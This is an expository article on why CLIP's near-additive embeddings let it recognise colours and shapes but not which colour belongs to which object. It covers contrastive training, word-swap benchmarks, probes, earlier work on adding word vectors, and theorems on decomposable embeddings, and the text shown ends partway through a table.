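# Additive structure in CLIP embeddings and why CLIP ignores who has what

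## CLIP, its matching score and the word-swap test

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a neural network that scores how well a text fits an image. OpenAI introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. The name now also covers later models of the same design. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026), by Harwath, Raj and colleagues, reports that most language models that accept images process them with a separately trained encoder, often CLIP or its close relative SigLIP. A few new systems, such as Google's Gemma-4 12B, do without one. CLIP-type models can also search collections of images and documents, and the benchmark *MultiHaystack* (2026) includes CLIP and the newer Jina-CLIP-V2 in that role.

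CLIP's scores are known to reflect quite reliably that a picture contains something red, something blue, a cube and a sphere, but only poorly that the red thing is the cube. On simple rendered scenes, CLIP's choice between the right caption and one with the colours swapped is close to chance. Separate work has found that CLIP's vectors for composite descriptions are close to sums of vectors for the parts. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so this additive structure may explain the confusion. Testing that explanation requires being precise about what CLIP computes and what each kind of experiment measures.

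### Two encoders and one score

A CLIP model consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which share no parameters and exchange no information while they run. The image encoder, usually a vision transformer, cuts the picture into square patches, processes them together and outputs one vector for the whole image. The text encoder processes the word pieces in a caption together and also outputs one vector. Linear projections bring both vectors to the same number of dimensions (512 in ViT-B/32, which many of the experiments use), and CLIP then divides each vector by its length. The resulting embedding is a point on a sphere of radius one.

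To compare an image with a text, CLIP takes the cosine of the angle between their embeddings $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

This cosine similarity ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. For vectors of length one, it equals the dot product $u\cdot v$, and $\|u-v\|^2=2(1-u\cdot v)$, so a higher score means the vectors are closer together. Scoring an image embedding against a text embedding in this way is called cross-modal matching. CLIP never compares the word "red" with the patch of the image where the cube is. Some other vision-language models process words and image regions together, but in CLIP, information about which attribute belongs to which object can affect the score only if the two finished vectors preserve it.

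### The contrastive loss

Training uses batches of $N$ image-caption pairs. Write $x_i$ for the embedding of the $i$-th image and $y_i$ for the embedding of its caption. The contrastive loss, as Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) set it out in *Mind the Gap*, is the average of two halves:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}\to\text{text}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

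$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}\to\text{image}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_j\cdot y_i/\tau)}$$

The fraction inside each logarithm is a softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one. The image-to-text half is small when each image's own caption gets most of the probability among the $N$ captions in the batch, and the text-to-image half is likewise small when each caption's own image does among the $N$ images. Training therefore raises the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of the $N^2-N$ false ones.

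The temperature $\tau$ controls how much a small difference in score matters. If two captions score 0.30 and 0.25 against an image, a softmax over the two gives the better caption about 51% of the probability at $\tau=1$ and over 99% at $\tau=0.01$. According to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, 2026), CLIP learns its temperature during training, starting at 0.07 and ending at about 0.01. So even weak information about the pairing in the embeddings could have a large effect on the loss, provided the batch contains a caption that only the pairing rules out.

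OpenAI trained CLIP on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs, which gave each image 32,767 wrong captions. These were the captions of the other images in the batch, so a caption with the same words as the correct one but the colours exchanged would appear only rarely, by chance. Researchers disagree on whether the loss still rewards binding attributes to objects.

A hard negative is a wrong caption or image deliberately added to the batch because it is easy to confuse with the right one. In *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) generated one hard negative for each caption by swapping nouns, adjectives or phrases within it. Each image is then compared with $2N$ captions instead of $N$. The altered captions enter only the image-to-text half of the loss, because no image in the batch matches them. The same training recipe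 also adds one hard negative image for each image, drawn from its three nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space.

### What the score is good for

CLIP is known largely for zero-shot classification, sorting images into classes without any training on those classes. The user writes one sentence per class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and embeds them all. The image is assigned to the class whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity to it. A softmax can turn the scores into probabilities, as in training.

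Retrieval uses the same comparison. Given a caption, the system ranks a collection of images by score, or given an image, it ranks captions. The usual measure is recall at 1, 5 or 10, which is the share of queries for which the right item appears in the top 1, 5 or 10 results.

Neither task requires much matching of properties to objects. "A photo of a dog" names one object and no properties, so there is nothing to match. In retrieval, the right caption usually mentions different things from the other captions, so a list of what is in the image is often enough to find it. A model can therefore do very well on both tasks and still confuse a red cube and a blue sphere with a blue cube and a red sphere.

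### The word-swap test

The word-swap test removes that way out. In its basic form it has one image and two captions, which contain the same words. Take the example that Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) use in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. The correct caption $t$ is "red cube and blue sphere", and the swapped caption $t'$ is "blue cube and red sphere". With $x$ for the embedding of the image, the model passes if

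$$x\cdot t > x\cdot t'$$

Guessing gives 50%. Since the vocabulary is the same on both sides, recognising the colours and the shapes is no help.

A swap can also exchange the roles of two objects. In a test by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, the model must choose between "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". They built tens of thousands of such items from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs annotated with objects, their attributes and the relations between them. For each item, they cropped the photograph to the smallest rectangle containing both objects and wrote the correct and the swapped caption. Their attribute items have the same form, for example "the crouched cat and the open door" against "the open cat and the crouched door".

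These examples also show a weakness in the test's design. The swapped captions describe implausible things, such as grass eating a horse or a cat being open, so a model could choose the correct caption because it is the more ordinary sentence, without using the image. If a model's preference between sentences instead favored the wrong captions, its accuracy could fall below 50%.

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) guards against this by using two images and two captions in each item. One item has the captions "the tree is in the shopping cart" and "the shopping cart is in the tree", with a picture for each. The text score counts an item as correct only if the model picks the right caption for both images, so a model that always prefers the same caption fails. The image score requires the right image for both captions, and the group score requires all four choices to be right.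 A model that scores at random succeeds with probability 1/4 on the text and image scores and 1/6 on the group score. A result of 30% is therefore above chance on Winoground, but below chance on a test with one image and two captions, where chance is 1/2.

### Binding and bag-of-words behaviour

Binding means recording which attribute belongs to which object, or which object plays which role, and not only which ones are present. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, give a strict definition for attributes, with two conditions. Concept recognition requires that every colour and shape in the scene score higher than every colour and shape that is absent. Object recognition requires the same of whole objects:

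$$\min_{o\,\in\,\text{scene}} s(x,o)\;>\;\max_{o'\,\notin\,\text{scene}} s(x,o')$$

where $s(x,o)$ is the score of the image against a description of object $o$. For the red cube and the blue sphere, "red cube" and "blue sphere" must both beat "blue cube", although blue and cube are both in the picture. A model binds if it meets both conditions.

The opposite is bag-of-words behaviour, the tendency to treat a caption or scene as an unordered collection of concepts. A perfect bag-of-words text encoder would give "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere" the same embedding, so the word-swap test would end in a tie. Real models only approach this. The term does not specify where in the model the behaviour comes from.

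Uselis and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of binding. In cross-modal binding, the cosine score itself meets the two conditions. In uni-modal binding, a classifier trained on one encoder's embeddings can recover the pairing. The word-swap test measures only cross-modal binding.

### Linear probes and explained variance

The standard tool for examining a single encoder is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. One keeps the model's weights fixed, collects its vectors $h$ for many inputs, and trains a classifier $\text{softmax}(Wh+b)$ to predict some label. If the classifier succeeds on new inputs, a linear rule can predict the label from the vectors.

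To test binding, Koishigarina and colleagues train a separate probe for each type of object. The probe for cubes takes the embedding of a scene with two objects and predicts the colour of the cube. If the embedding held only the collection {red, blue, cube, sphere}, the probe could do no better than chance at choosing between red and blue. Each combination of colour and object appears in only one of the training, validation and test sets, so a probe can't succeed by memorising combinations.

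Probe scores are most informative when compared with a baseline, because even a network with random weights can make a task easier. Alain and Bengio found that on images of handwritten digits, the features of an untrained network cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also stresses that a probe shows that information is available, but not that the model uses it. This limitation is central for CLIP because a probe learns which directions of the embedding carry the colour of the cube, while cosine similarity has no weights to adjust.

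Additivity has a measure of its own, $R^2$, the share of variance that a reconstruction explains. Let $f(s)$ be the embedding of scene $s$, $\hat f(s)$ a reconstruction of it (for example the vector for one object plus the vector for the other), and $\bar f$ the average embedding. Then

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_s\|f(s)-\hat f(s)\|^2}{\sum_s\|f(s)-\bar f\|^2}$$

An $R^2$ of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means one no better than using the average embedding for every scene. Reconstructions worse than that score below zero. $R^2$ measures the share of variance explained, which doesn't necessarily reflect importance. If a sum of colour and shape vectors reaches 0.9, the remaining tenth of the variance may be noise, or it may encode which colour goes with which shape in a form that a probe can easily read.

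### The gap between images and texts

CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the sphere, even when they belong to matching pairs, and this separation is another possible reason CLIP ignores who has what. Liang and colleagues named it the modality gap and measured a distance of 0.82 between the centres of the image and text embeddings. They traced it to the start of training, when two randomly initialised encoders each produce a narrow cone of vectors pointing in its own direction, and to a contrastive loss that then keeps the cones apart.

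Researchers still debate the cause of the gap. Mager and colleagues gave two encoders identical starting weights and trained them on altered copies of the same digit images, so there was no initial gap and both encoders saw the same kind of data. At low temperature, a gap opened immediately. This suggests that initialisation is not a necessary cause and makes the loss a more likely one.

A constant gap between image and text embeddings does little to explain failed word-swap tests. The test depends on the difference $x\cdot t-x\cdot t'=x\cdot(t-t')$. Shifting all text embeddings by the same vector does not change $t-t'$, apart from a small effect of rescaling to length one. Shifting all image embeddings by the same vector adds the same amount to this difference for every image, so it favors one caption regardless of the image. This can make individual answers wrong, but it removes no information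 about pairing from either embedding.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of CLIP's weakness often conflate three claims: that its embeddings are additive, that they lack information about which object has which attribute, and that the matching score ignores this information. $R^2$ measures additivity, probes test whether the embeddings contain the information, and word-swap tests check whether the score uses it.

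An additive embedding necessarily loses the information about which colour belongs to which shape only if it is a sum of separate colour and shape vectors. If an embedding were exactly "red" plus "cube" plus "blue" plus "sphere", swapping the colours would give the same sum. If it is instead the sum of one vector for "red cube" and one for "blue sphere", it can still differ from the sum for "blue cube" and "red sphere", as long as the vector for "red cube" is not just a colour vector plus a shape vector.

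Nor does a failed word-swap test show that the encoders lost the pairing. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the embeddings of the two scenes with the colours exchanged, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ those of their captions. To choose correctly for both images, a model needs $x_1\cdot(t_1-t_2)>0$ and $x_2\cdot(t_1-t_2)<0$, and subtracting one from the other gives

$$(x_1-x_2)\cdot(t_1-t_2)>0$$

The image encoder may separate the two scenes clearly, and the text encoder the two captions. But if $x_1-x_2$ is at right angles to $t_1-t_2$, their dot product is zero and the model gets at least one of the images wrong. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show that either encoder failed to record who has what. However, if either encoder gives both arrangements the same embedding, no score computed from the embeddings can tell them apart.

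Uselis and colleagues report that CLIP's embeddings of two-object scenes are close to sums of object vectors. They also report that probes can recover which colour goes with which object from these embeddings, but matching across image and text still fails.

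## Adding word vectors before CLIP

Researchers were adding word vectors long before CLIP, and they knew that a sum discards word order. They measured how much meaning a sum preserves, worked out why adding works so well for some models' vectors, and designed other operations that preserve which word goes with which.

### Vectors built from contexts

A distributional model represents a word by the contexts in which it occurs, on the assumption that words with similar contexts have similar meanings. "Boat" and "ship" both turn up near "sail" and "sailor", so they get similar vectors. In the simplest version, each component of the vector stands for one context word. Mitchell and Lapata (2010), in *Composition in Distributional Models of Semantics*, used the 2,000 most common context words in a large collection of British English, leaving out function words such as "the". They counted how often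 each context word $c$ came within five words of the target word $t$, and set the component to

$$v_c(t)=\frac{p(c\mid t)}{p(c)}$$

A value of 3 means $c$ is three times as frequent near $t$ as it is overall. The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words. Word order is already lost, because "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" add the same counts to the same vectors.

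Latent Semantic Analysis (LSA) starts from a table of weighted word counts, with a row for each word and a column for each passage. A singular value decomposition then compresses the table to a few hundred dimensions. Words can end up with similar vectors even if they never appear in the same passage. LSA represents a passage by the average of its word vectors, which points in the same direction as their sum and so gives the same cosine similarities.

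### Grading essays without word order

In *How Well Can Passage Meaning be Derived without Using Word Order?*, Landauer, Laham and colleagues (1997) compared LSA with human graders. They had 94 undergraduates each write an essay of about 250 words on the human heart and take a 40-point short-answer test on the same topic. Two professional readers graded each essay from 1 to 5 for how much correct knowledge it conveyed. LSA learned its word vectors from 27 encyclopedia articles. Its grade for an essay combined the length of the essay's vector with the average human grade of the ten most similar essays, weighted by similarity.

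The two readers' grades correlated at 0.77 with each other, and LSA's grades correlated at 0.77 with the readers' average. LSA's grades also predicted the short-answer scores better than the readers' grades did (0.81 against 0.70). These LSA grades were based on the human grades of similar essays, but when the researchers instead used each essay's similarity to a section of a biology textbook, the correlation with the short-answer test was still 0.77. Essay length doesn't explain LSA's correlation with the test, because word count did not correlate with the test scores.

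On 273 psychology essays, LSA's correlation with the average reader was 0.64, and the readers' correlation with each other was 0.65. But agreement between readers was sometimes a low standard, with a correlation of only 0.19 for essays on attachment in children.

Essays on a single topic differ mainly in how much correct information they contain, and much of that difference shows in their choice of words. But if a student wrote that arteries carry blood to the heart and veins carry it away, the essay would get the same vector as a correct essay with the same words. Landauer and colleagues accept that order matters for facts such as who bit whom. They give two sentences with the same content words, one about an office worker with a drinking problem and the other about a manager who hits a colleague with a bottle. They reply that such examples show only that order sometimes matters, and are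 almost no evidence of how much it contributes to ordinary text. That is a fair point about essays, but order matters in every item of a word-swap test.

### Adding and multiplying

Mitchell and Lapata (2008), in *Vector-based Models of Semantic Composition*, tested addition on short sentences, where fine distinctions count for more. They compared two simple ways of combining vectors $u$ and $v$ into a vector $p$. The additive rule is $p_i=u_i+v_i$ and the multiplicative rule is $p_i=u_iv_i$, applied to each component $i$. Their made-up example has five context words:

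| | animal | stable | village | gallop | jockey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse | 0 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| run | 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| sum | 1 | 14 | 6 | 14 | 4 |
| product | 0 | 48 | 8 | 40 | 0 |

Adding two word vectors keeps everything in both, whereas multiplying them component by component emphasises what they share. In the product, the components for "stable" and "gallop" dominate, and any component that is zero in one vector disappears.

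The test used verbs whose sense depends on the subject. A fire that glowed is more like a fire that burned than one that beamed, but a face that glowed is more like a face that beamed. Forty-nine native speakers rated the similarity of such sentence pairs from 1 to 7, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the cosine similarities each rule produced. The correlation was 0.04 for addition, lower than the 0.08 from comparing the verbs alone. It was 0.17 for multiplication and 0.19 for a weighted mixture of the two, still far below the 0.40 correlation between one person's ratings and those of the others.

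Addition did so badly because the noun cancels when two sentences share it. Subtracting "fire" plus "burned" from "fire" plus "glowed" leaves "glowed" minus "burned", so the distance between the two sentences is the same whether the noun is "fire" or "face". Cosine similarity depends somewhat on the noun, but adding "fire" still can't pick out one sense of "glowed".

In their 2010 study, Mitchell and Lapata moved on to two-word phrases and more rules. They collected ratings from 204 people for pairs such as "vast amount" and "large quantity". With the context-word vectors described above, the correlations were:

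| Rule | Adjective–noun | Noun–noun | Verb–object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Weighted addition | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Multiplication | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Tensor product | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Circular convolution | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Agreement between people | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

Multiplication's advantage over addition depended on the kind of vector. When the researchers represented words by their probabilities under 100 automatically discovered topics, addition scored 0.37, 0.45 and 0.40, while multiplication scored 0.25, 0.45 and 0.34. Most topics have a value near zero for any given word, so multiplying erased useful information.

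Multiplication, like addition, gives the same result whatever the order of the words. It could still rank first in the table because people never had to compare a phrase with the same words in a different order.

### Why word2vec vectors add

Addition became much more popular with word2vec, a family of small neural networks that learn word vectors by prediction instead of counting. Its skip-gram model learns two vectors for each word $a$. One, $u_a$, serves to predict the words around $a$, and the other, $v_a$, serves when $a$ is itself the word to predict. The probability of finding $w$ near $a$ is

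$$p(w\mid a)=\frac{\exp(u_a\cdot v_w)}{Z_a}$$

where $Z_a$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, found that the closest vector to "Vietnam" plus "capital" was "Hanoi". For "Russian" plus "river" it was "Moscow", with "Volga River" in second place.

Their explanation starts from the exponential. Multiplying the predictions of two words $a$ and $b$ adds their vectors:

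$$p(w\mid a)\,p(w\mid b)=\frac{\exp\big((u_a+u_b)\cdot v_w\big)}{Z_aZ_b}$$

The summed vector therefore gives higher probability to words that both $a$ and $b$ predict. Mikolov and colleagues compare this to a logical AND. If "Hanoi" occurs among words that are common near both "Vietnam" and "capital", its vector should be close to the sum.

Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney (2017), in *Skip-Gram*, turned this into a theorem. They define the paraphrase of a set of words as the vector whose predictions come closest to those of the whole set. Under skip-gram's assumptions, two words together predict

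$$p(w\mid a,b)\propto\frac{p(w\mid a)\,p(w\mid b)}{p(w)}$$

If all words are equally frequent, $p(w)$ is constant and $u_a+u_b$ is exactly the paraphrase. Otherwise, the right combination is generally not a sum. Real word frequencies are very uneven, and Gittens and colleagues call the assumption of equal frequencies unrealistic, though they note that addition works better when training evens out the frequencies.

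Analogies follow from the same result. Suppose "man" paraphrases "woman" together with some set of words $R$, and "king" paraphrases "queen" together with the same $R$. Then $u_{\text{man}}=u_{\text{woman}}+u_R$ and $u_{\text{king}}=u_{\text{queen}}+u_R$, and subtracting one from the other gives

$$u_{\text{queen}}=u_{\text{king}}-u_{\text{man}}+u_{\text{woman}}$$

*Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) disputes Allen and Hospedales's later version of this account, which relies on "king" and "woman" together predicting nearly the same words as "queen" and "man".

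Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, arrive at sums by another route. They model a text as the product of a slowly drifting topic vector $c$, with each word $w$ appearing with probability proportional to $\exp(c\cdot v_w)$. Neighbouring words share nearly the same topic, so their joint probability depends on the average of $\exp(c\cdot(v_w+v_{w'}))$ over all topics. If the topics and the word vectors are spread evenly in all directions, this gives

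$$\log p(w,w')\approx\frac{\|v_w+v_{w'}\|^2}{2d}-2\log Z$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $Z$ a constant. The PMI of the two words is then about $v_w\cdot v_{w'}/d$. Exchanging $w$ and $w'$ changes neither formula. *Understanding Composition of Word Embeddings via Tensor Decomposition* (2019) extends the model to syntax by adding a tensor.

*Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) points out that CLIP's loss has the same log-linear form as word2vec's, so in CLIP too a product of probabilities corresponds to a sum of vectors. But with word2vec the user adds the vectors, while CLIP's text encoder processes the whole phrase and could in principle give "red cube" a vector unrelated to any sum.

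### Operations that keep the pairing

A vector model must give "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" different vectors while still reflecting that both sentences involve the same two people. Adding word vectors captures the shared people but produces the same vector for both sentences. If John-as-lover and John-as-beloved instead get unrelated vectors, the model can distinguish the sentences, but the vectors no longer reflect that John is the same person in both.

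One proposal, by Marco Baroni and Roberto Zamparelli in 2010, treats adjectives as operations on nouns. Lewis, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, who test CLIP against several composition models, describe the rule: a noun is a vector, an adjective is a matrix, and the phrase is their product. Let $R$ and $B$ be the matrices for "red" and "blue", and $c$ and $s$ the vectors for "cube" and "sphere". Adding the two phrases in each scene and subtracting one scene from the other gives

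$$(Rc+Bs)-(Bc+Rs)=(R-B)(c-s)$$

which is normally not zero. The price is that with 512-dimensional nouns, each adjective needs 262,144 numbers.

Paul Smolensky proposed the tensor product for this purpose in 1990. The tensor product $u\otimes v$ is the table of all products $u_iv_j$. Take "red" as $(1,0)$ and "blue" as $(0,1)$, and likewise "cube" as $(1,0)$ and "sphere" as $(0,1)$. With colours as rows and shapes as columns, the two scenes become

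$$\text{red}\otimes\text{cube}+\text{blue}\otimes\text{sphere}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

$$\text{blue}\otimes\text{cube}+\text{red}\otimes\text{sphere}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the first table by the vector for "red" returns $(1,0)$, the vector for "cube". This works only if each colour is multiplied by its shape before the products are added. Adding the colours together and the shapes together first gives $(1,1)\otimes(1,1)$, a table of ones, for both scenes. The same method distinguishes roles, because binding John to "lover" and Mary to "beloved" gives a different total from the reverse.

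Tensor products grow quickly. Two 512-dimensional vectors produce 262,144 numbers, and binding a third produces over 134 million. Tony Plate's answer was circular convolution, which adds up the entries of the table along wrapped-around diagonals:

$$p_i=\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}u_j\,v_{(i-j)\bmod n}$$

For the "horse" and "run" vectors above, this compresses 25 products into five numbers, $(80, 62, 66, 50, 116)$. The result has the same size as the original vectors, but the compression adds noise. To recover a word, one applies an approximate inverse and looks for the closest match among all known vectors. This works well when the vectors have random components, but the components of word vectors built from text aren't random.

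That helps explain why circular convolution did poorly in the ratings study. Also, as Mitchell and Lapata observe, storing two words so they can be recovered later is a different task from modelling how their meanings blend. The low correlations are evidence against circular convolution as a model of similarity, but not as a way to record who has what.

Sensitivity to word order is also different from binding. Component-wise multiplication ignores order within a phrase, but "red" times "cube" plus "blue" times "sphere" generally differs from "blue" times "cube" plus "red" times "sphere". Weighted addition can distinguish word orders without binding colours to objects. If subjects get more weight than objects, "horse eats grass" and "grass eats horse" have different sums, but "a red cube and a blue sphere" still has the same sum as "a blue cube and a red sphere".

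### Tests that a sum can pass

Mitchell and Lapata had already suggested in 2008 that addition did well in earlier applications because they were more concerned with the gist of a document than the meaning of its sentences. In *Evaluating Distributional Models of Semantics for Syntactically Invariant Inference* (2012), Cheung and Penn criticised the field's reliance on word-level tests and argued for judging phrase vectors by the inferences they support.

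Suppose that a share $q$ of the items in a two-choice test depends on word order. A model that ignores order, guesses on those items and gets all the others right will score $1-q/2$. If order matters for 2% of items, the model will score 99%, and handling order perfectly would add only one percentage point. A high score on such a test is therefore no evidence that a model represents order. Yuksekgonul and colleagues later made a similar argument about image retrieval by shuffling the words in the captions.

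## What a sum of vectors can and cannot record

There are good reasons to expect CLIP's vector for "red cube" to be close to the sum of a vector for "red" and a vector for "cube". These reasons apply much better to pictures of one object than to scenes with two, whose vectors can be sums in more than one way.

### Decomposable embeddings

Trager and colleagues start from a set of phrases built from factors, such as two colours and two shapes, which give four phrases. Let $z=(z_1,\dots,z_k)$ be a choice of one value for each of $k$ factors, and $u_z$ the embedding of the resulting phrase. The embeddings are decomposable if every value has a vector of its own such that

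$$u_z=u_{z_1}+u_{z_2}+\dots+u_{z_k}$$

holds for all combinations at once. Any single vector can be split into two parts, so the definition only has force because the same "red" vector must serve for both "red cube" and "red sphere".

An equivalent test uses differences. The embeddings are decomposable exactly when changing one factor always adds the same vector, whatever the other factors are:

$$u_{\text{red cube}}-u_{\text{blue cube}}=u_{\text{red sphere}}-u_{\text{blue sphere}}$$

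If the embeddings are sums, the shape vector cancels on each side and the equation holds. Conversely, if the differences are equal, adding the step from red to blue and the step from cube to sphere to "red cube" gives "blue sphere". Every phrase is then a fixed starting point plus one step per factor. The four phrases form a parallelogram, as "king", "man", "queen" and "woman" do in an ideal word2vec analogy.

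The separate vectors are not unique, since adding something to both colours and subtracting it from both shapes leaves every sum unchanged. Trager and colleagues remove this freedom by taking out the overall mean $u_0$ and requiring the vectors of each factor to add up to zero. The resulting vectors are the ideal words, which one can compute by averaging. A factor with $n_i$ values now contributes at most $n_i-1$ independent directions, because its last vector is minus the sum of the others. All the embeddings together therefore span at most

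$$1+\sum_{i=1}^{k}(n_i-1)$$

dimensions. For eight colours and three shapes this is 10, whereas 24 unrelated vectors would span 24. For 115 adjectives and 245 nouns it is 359, although there are 28,175 phrases. Arbitrary embeddings practically never fit into so little space, so additivity is a substantial claim about a model.

Trager, Achille and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions*, give an exact account of what a sum leaves out. With two factors, every embedding is the mean plus two ideal words plus an interaction term. For two colours and two shapes, the interaction term of "red cube" is

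$$\tfrac14\left(u_{\text{red cube}}-u_{\text{blue cube}}-u_{\text{red sphere}}+u_{\text{blue sphere}}\right)$$

which is zero exactly when the parallelogram closes. Interaction terms between factors with $n_1$ and $n_2$ values can take up $(n_1-1)(n_2-1)$ further dimensions. For eight colours and three shapes that is 14, which together with the 10 above makes up the full 24.

### Additivity as independence

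Why would training produce such a structure? Trager and colleagues answer by reading CLIP as a model of probabilities. Let $v_y$ be the embedding of image $y$, with the temperature absorbed into the vectors. The softmax gives each phrase a probability proportional to $\exp(u_z\cdot v_y)$. If $u_z$ is a sum, this exponential is a product of terms that each depend on the image and a single value, and it follows that

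$$p(z\mid y)=p(z_1\mid y)\,p(z_2\mid y)\cdots p(z_k\mid y)$$

This is conditional independence, meaning that for a given image, learning the colour doesn't change the probabilities of the shapes. If an image makes "red" 90% likely and "cube" 80% likely, then "red cube" must be 72% likely and "blue sphere" 2%.

The converse also holds, provided that the image embeddings span the whole space. The 2024 paper shows this by considering one image at a time. Colour and shape are independent for a given image exactly when the image's vector is at right angles to the text's interaction terms. If independence holds for a set of images that spans the space, the interaction terms are at right angles to every vector in the space, so they must be zero. If the images don't span the space, the interaction terms can be nonzero in directions at right angles to all the images without affecting any probability.

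Independence is a reasonable assumption for a picture of one object. It is false for a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, as a short argument shows (worked here, not taken from a source). A model that binds should divide its probability between "a red cube" and "a blue sphere" and give almost none to "a blue cube" or "a red sphere". Each colour then has probability 1/2 and so does each shape, but the colour determines the shape. Under independence, all four phrases would get 1/4. The scores have the same problem. If the embeddings of the four phrases are additive, then for any image embedding $x$

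$$x\cdot u_{\text{red cube}}+x\cdot u_{\text{blue sphere}}=x\cdot u_{\text{blue cube}}+x\cdot u_{\text{red sphere}}$$

The two objects in the scene therefore can't both score higher than the two absent ones, however good the image encoder is. If phrase embeddings are exactly additive, binding in the strict sense defined earlier is impossible.

### Why additivity is still likely

Exact independence is a strong condition even for pictures of one object, so Trager and colleagues also examine weaker conditions that concern only rankings. For captions such as "a photo of a dog on a beach", the first condition is that the most likely animal for an image is the same whichever place the caption names. The second, stronger condition is that the whole ranking of animals stays the same. With only two animals, the two conditions are equivalent.

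If an image meets the first condition for both animal and place, replacing the caption embeddings with their closest additive approximations doesn't change which caption scores highest. The additive approximation scores an animal by its average score over places, and an animal that scores highest in every place also has the highest average. So a model can have sizeable interaction terms and still classify just as well without them.

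The second condition gives a stronger result if it holds for image vectors pointing in every direction. "Dog minus cat" on the beach and "dog minus cat" in the forest must then have dot products of the same sign with every image vector, which is possible only if the two differences point the same way. The same is true of "beach minus forest" with a dog and with a cat. Opposite sides of the figure are therefore parallel, so unless all four points lie on one line, a case that Trager and colleagues exclude, the figure is a parallelogram and the embeddings are exactly additive.

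CLIP's embeddings of real images lie in a narrow cone instead of pointing in every direction, so this theorem supports only a tendency towards additivity. The ranking condition also fails in scenes with two objects. For an image of a red cube and a blue sphere, red should rank above blue when the caption mentions a cube, and blue should rank above red when it mentions a sphere. A model that ranks the colours in the same order for both shapes fails to bind colour to shape.

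Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, ask what image embeddings must look like if linear classifiers are to recognise familiar concepts in combinations absent from their training data. Suppose there are $k$ concepts with two values each. The training set contains one combination and the $k$ others that differ from it in a single concept. For colour, shape and size, that is four of the eight possible objects. The linear classifiers trained on these four, one for each concept, must classify all eight correctly. They also require stability, which means that training on a different set of this kind leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged.

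Under these conditions, and with standard training by gradient descent, they prove that the embeddings must be sums of one vector per concept, and that the step from red to blue must be at right angles to the step from cube to sphere. Part of this follows from the embeddings having equal length (worked here). If CLIP embeddings were exactly additive, those for red cube, blue cube, red sphere and blue sphere would form a parallelogram with all four corners the same distance from the origin, and such a parallelogram has to be a rectangle.

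Uselis and colleagues call exact stability an idealisation, and they find that existing models only partly satisfy the predicted geometry. They also note that a single list of concepts can't capture how attributes bind to objects. Their theorem explains why a model that handles unusual combinations would have separate, reusable directions for "red" and "cube", but it doesn't imply that an embedding of two objects must consist only of these directions.

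### Three ways to add up a scene

*The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) describes a scene as a set of object-attribute pairs, so swapping attributes between two objects changes the pairs but not the words. Whether a sum of vectors changes with the swap depends on which vectors are added. The rest of the comparison is derived here from the definitions, except where a source is named.

In a concept-level sum, each colour and each shape has one vector. If $r$, $b$, $c$ and $s$ are the vectors for red, blue, cube and sphere, then a red cube with a blue sphere and a blue cube with a red sphere both sum to $r+c+b+s$, so no classifier, however complicated, can tell them apart.

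The second possibility is to tag each concept with its position, such as its place in a sentence or its side of a picture. Let $r_1$ stand for red in the first position and $r_2$ for red in the second. The scene becomes $r_1+c_1+b_2+s_2$ and its swap becomes $b_1+c_1+r_2+s_2$, which is a different vector. The definition of decomposable embeddings gives the same kind of sum for captions of the form "a [colour] [shape] and a [colour] [shape]" if each of the four slots is a factor. A text encoder can therefore be perfectly decomposable in this sense without being a bag of words.

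The pairing is nevertheless hard to read from such a code. Consider four scenes in which the cube can come first or second:

| First object | Second object | Embedding | Colour of the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| red cube | blue sphere | $r_1+c_1+b_2+s_2$ | red |
| blue sphere | red cube | $b_1+s_1+r_2+c_2$ | red |
| blue cube | red sphere | $b_1+c_1+r_2+s_2$ | blue |
| red sphere | blue cube | $r_1+s_1+b_2+c_2$ | blue |

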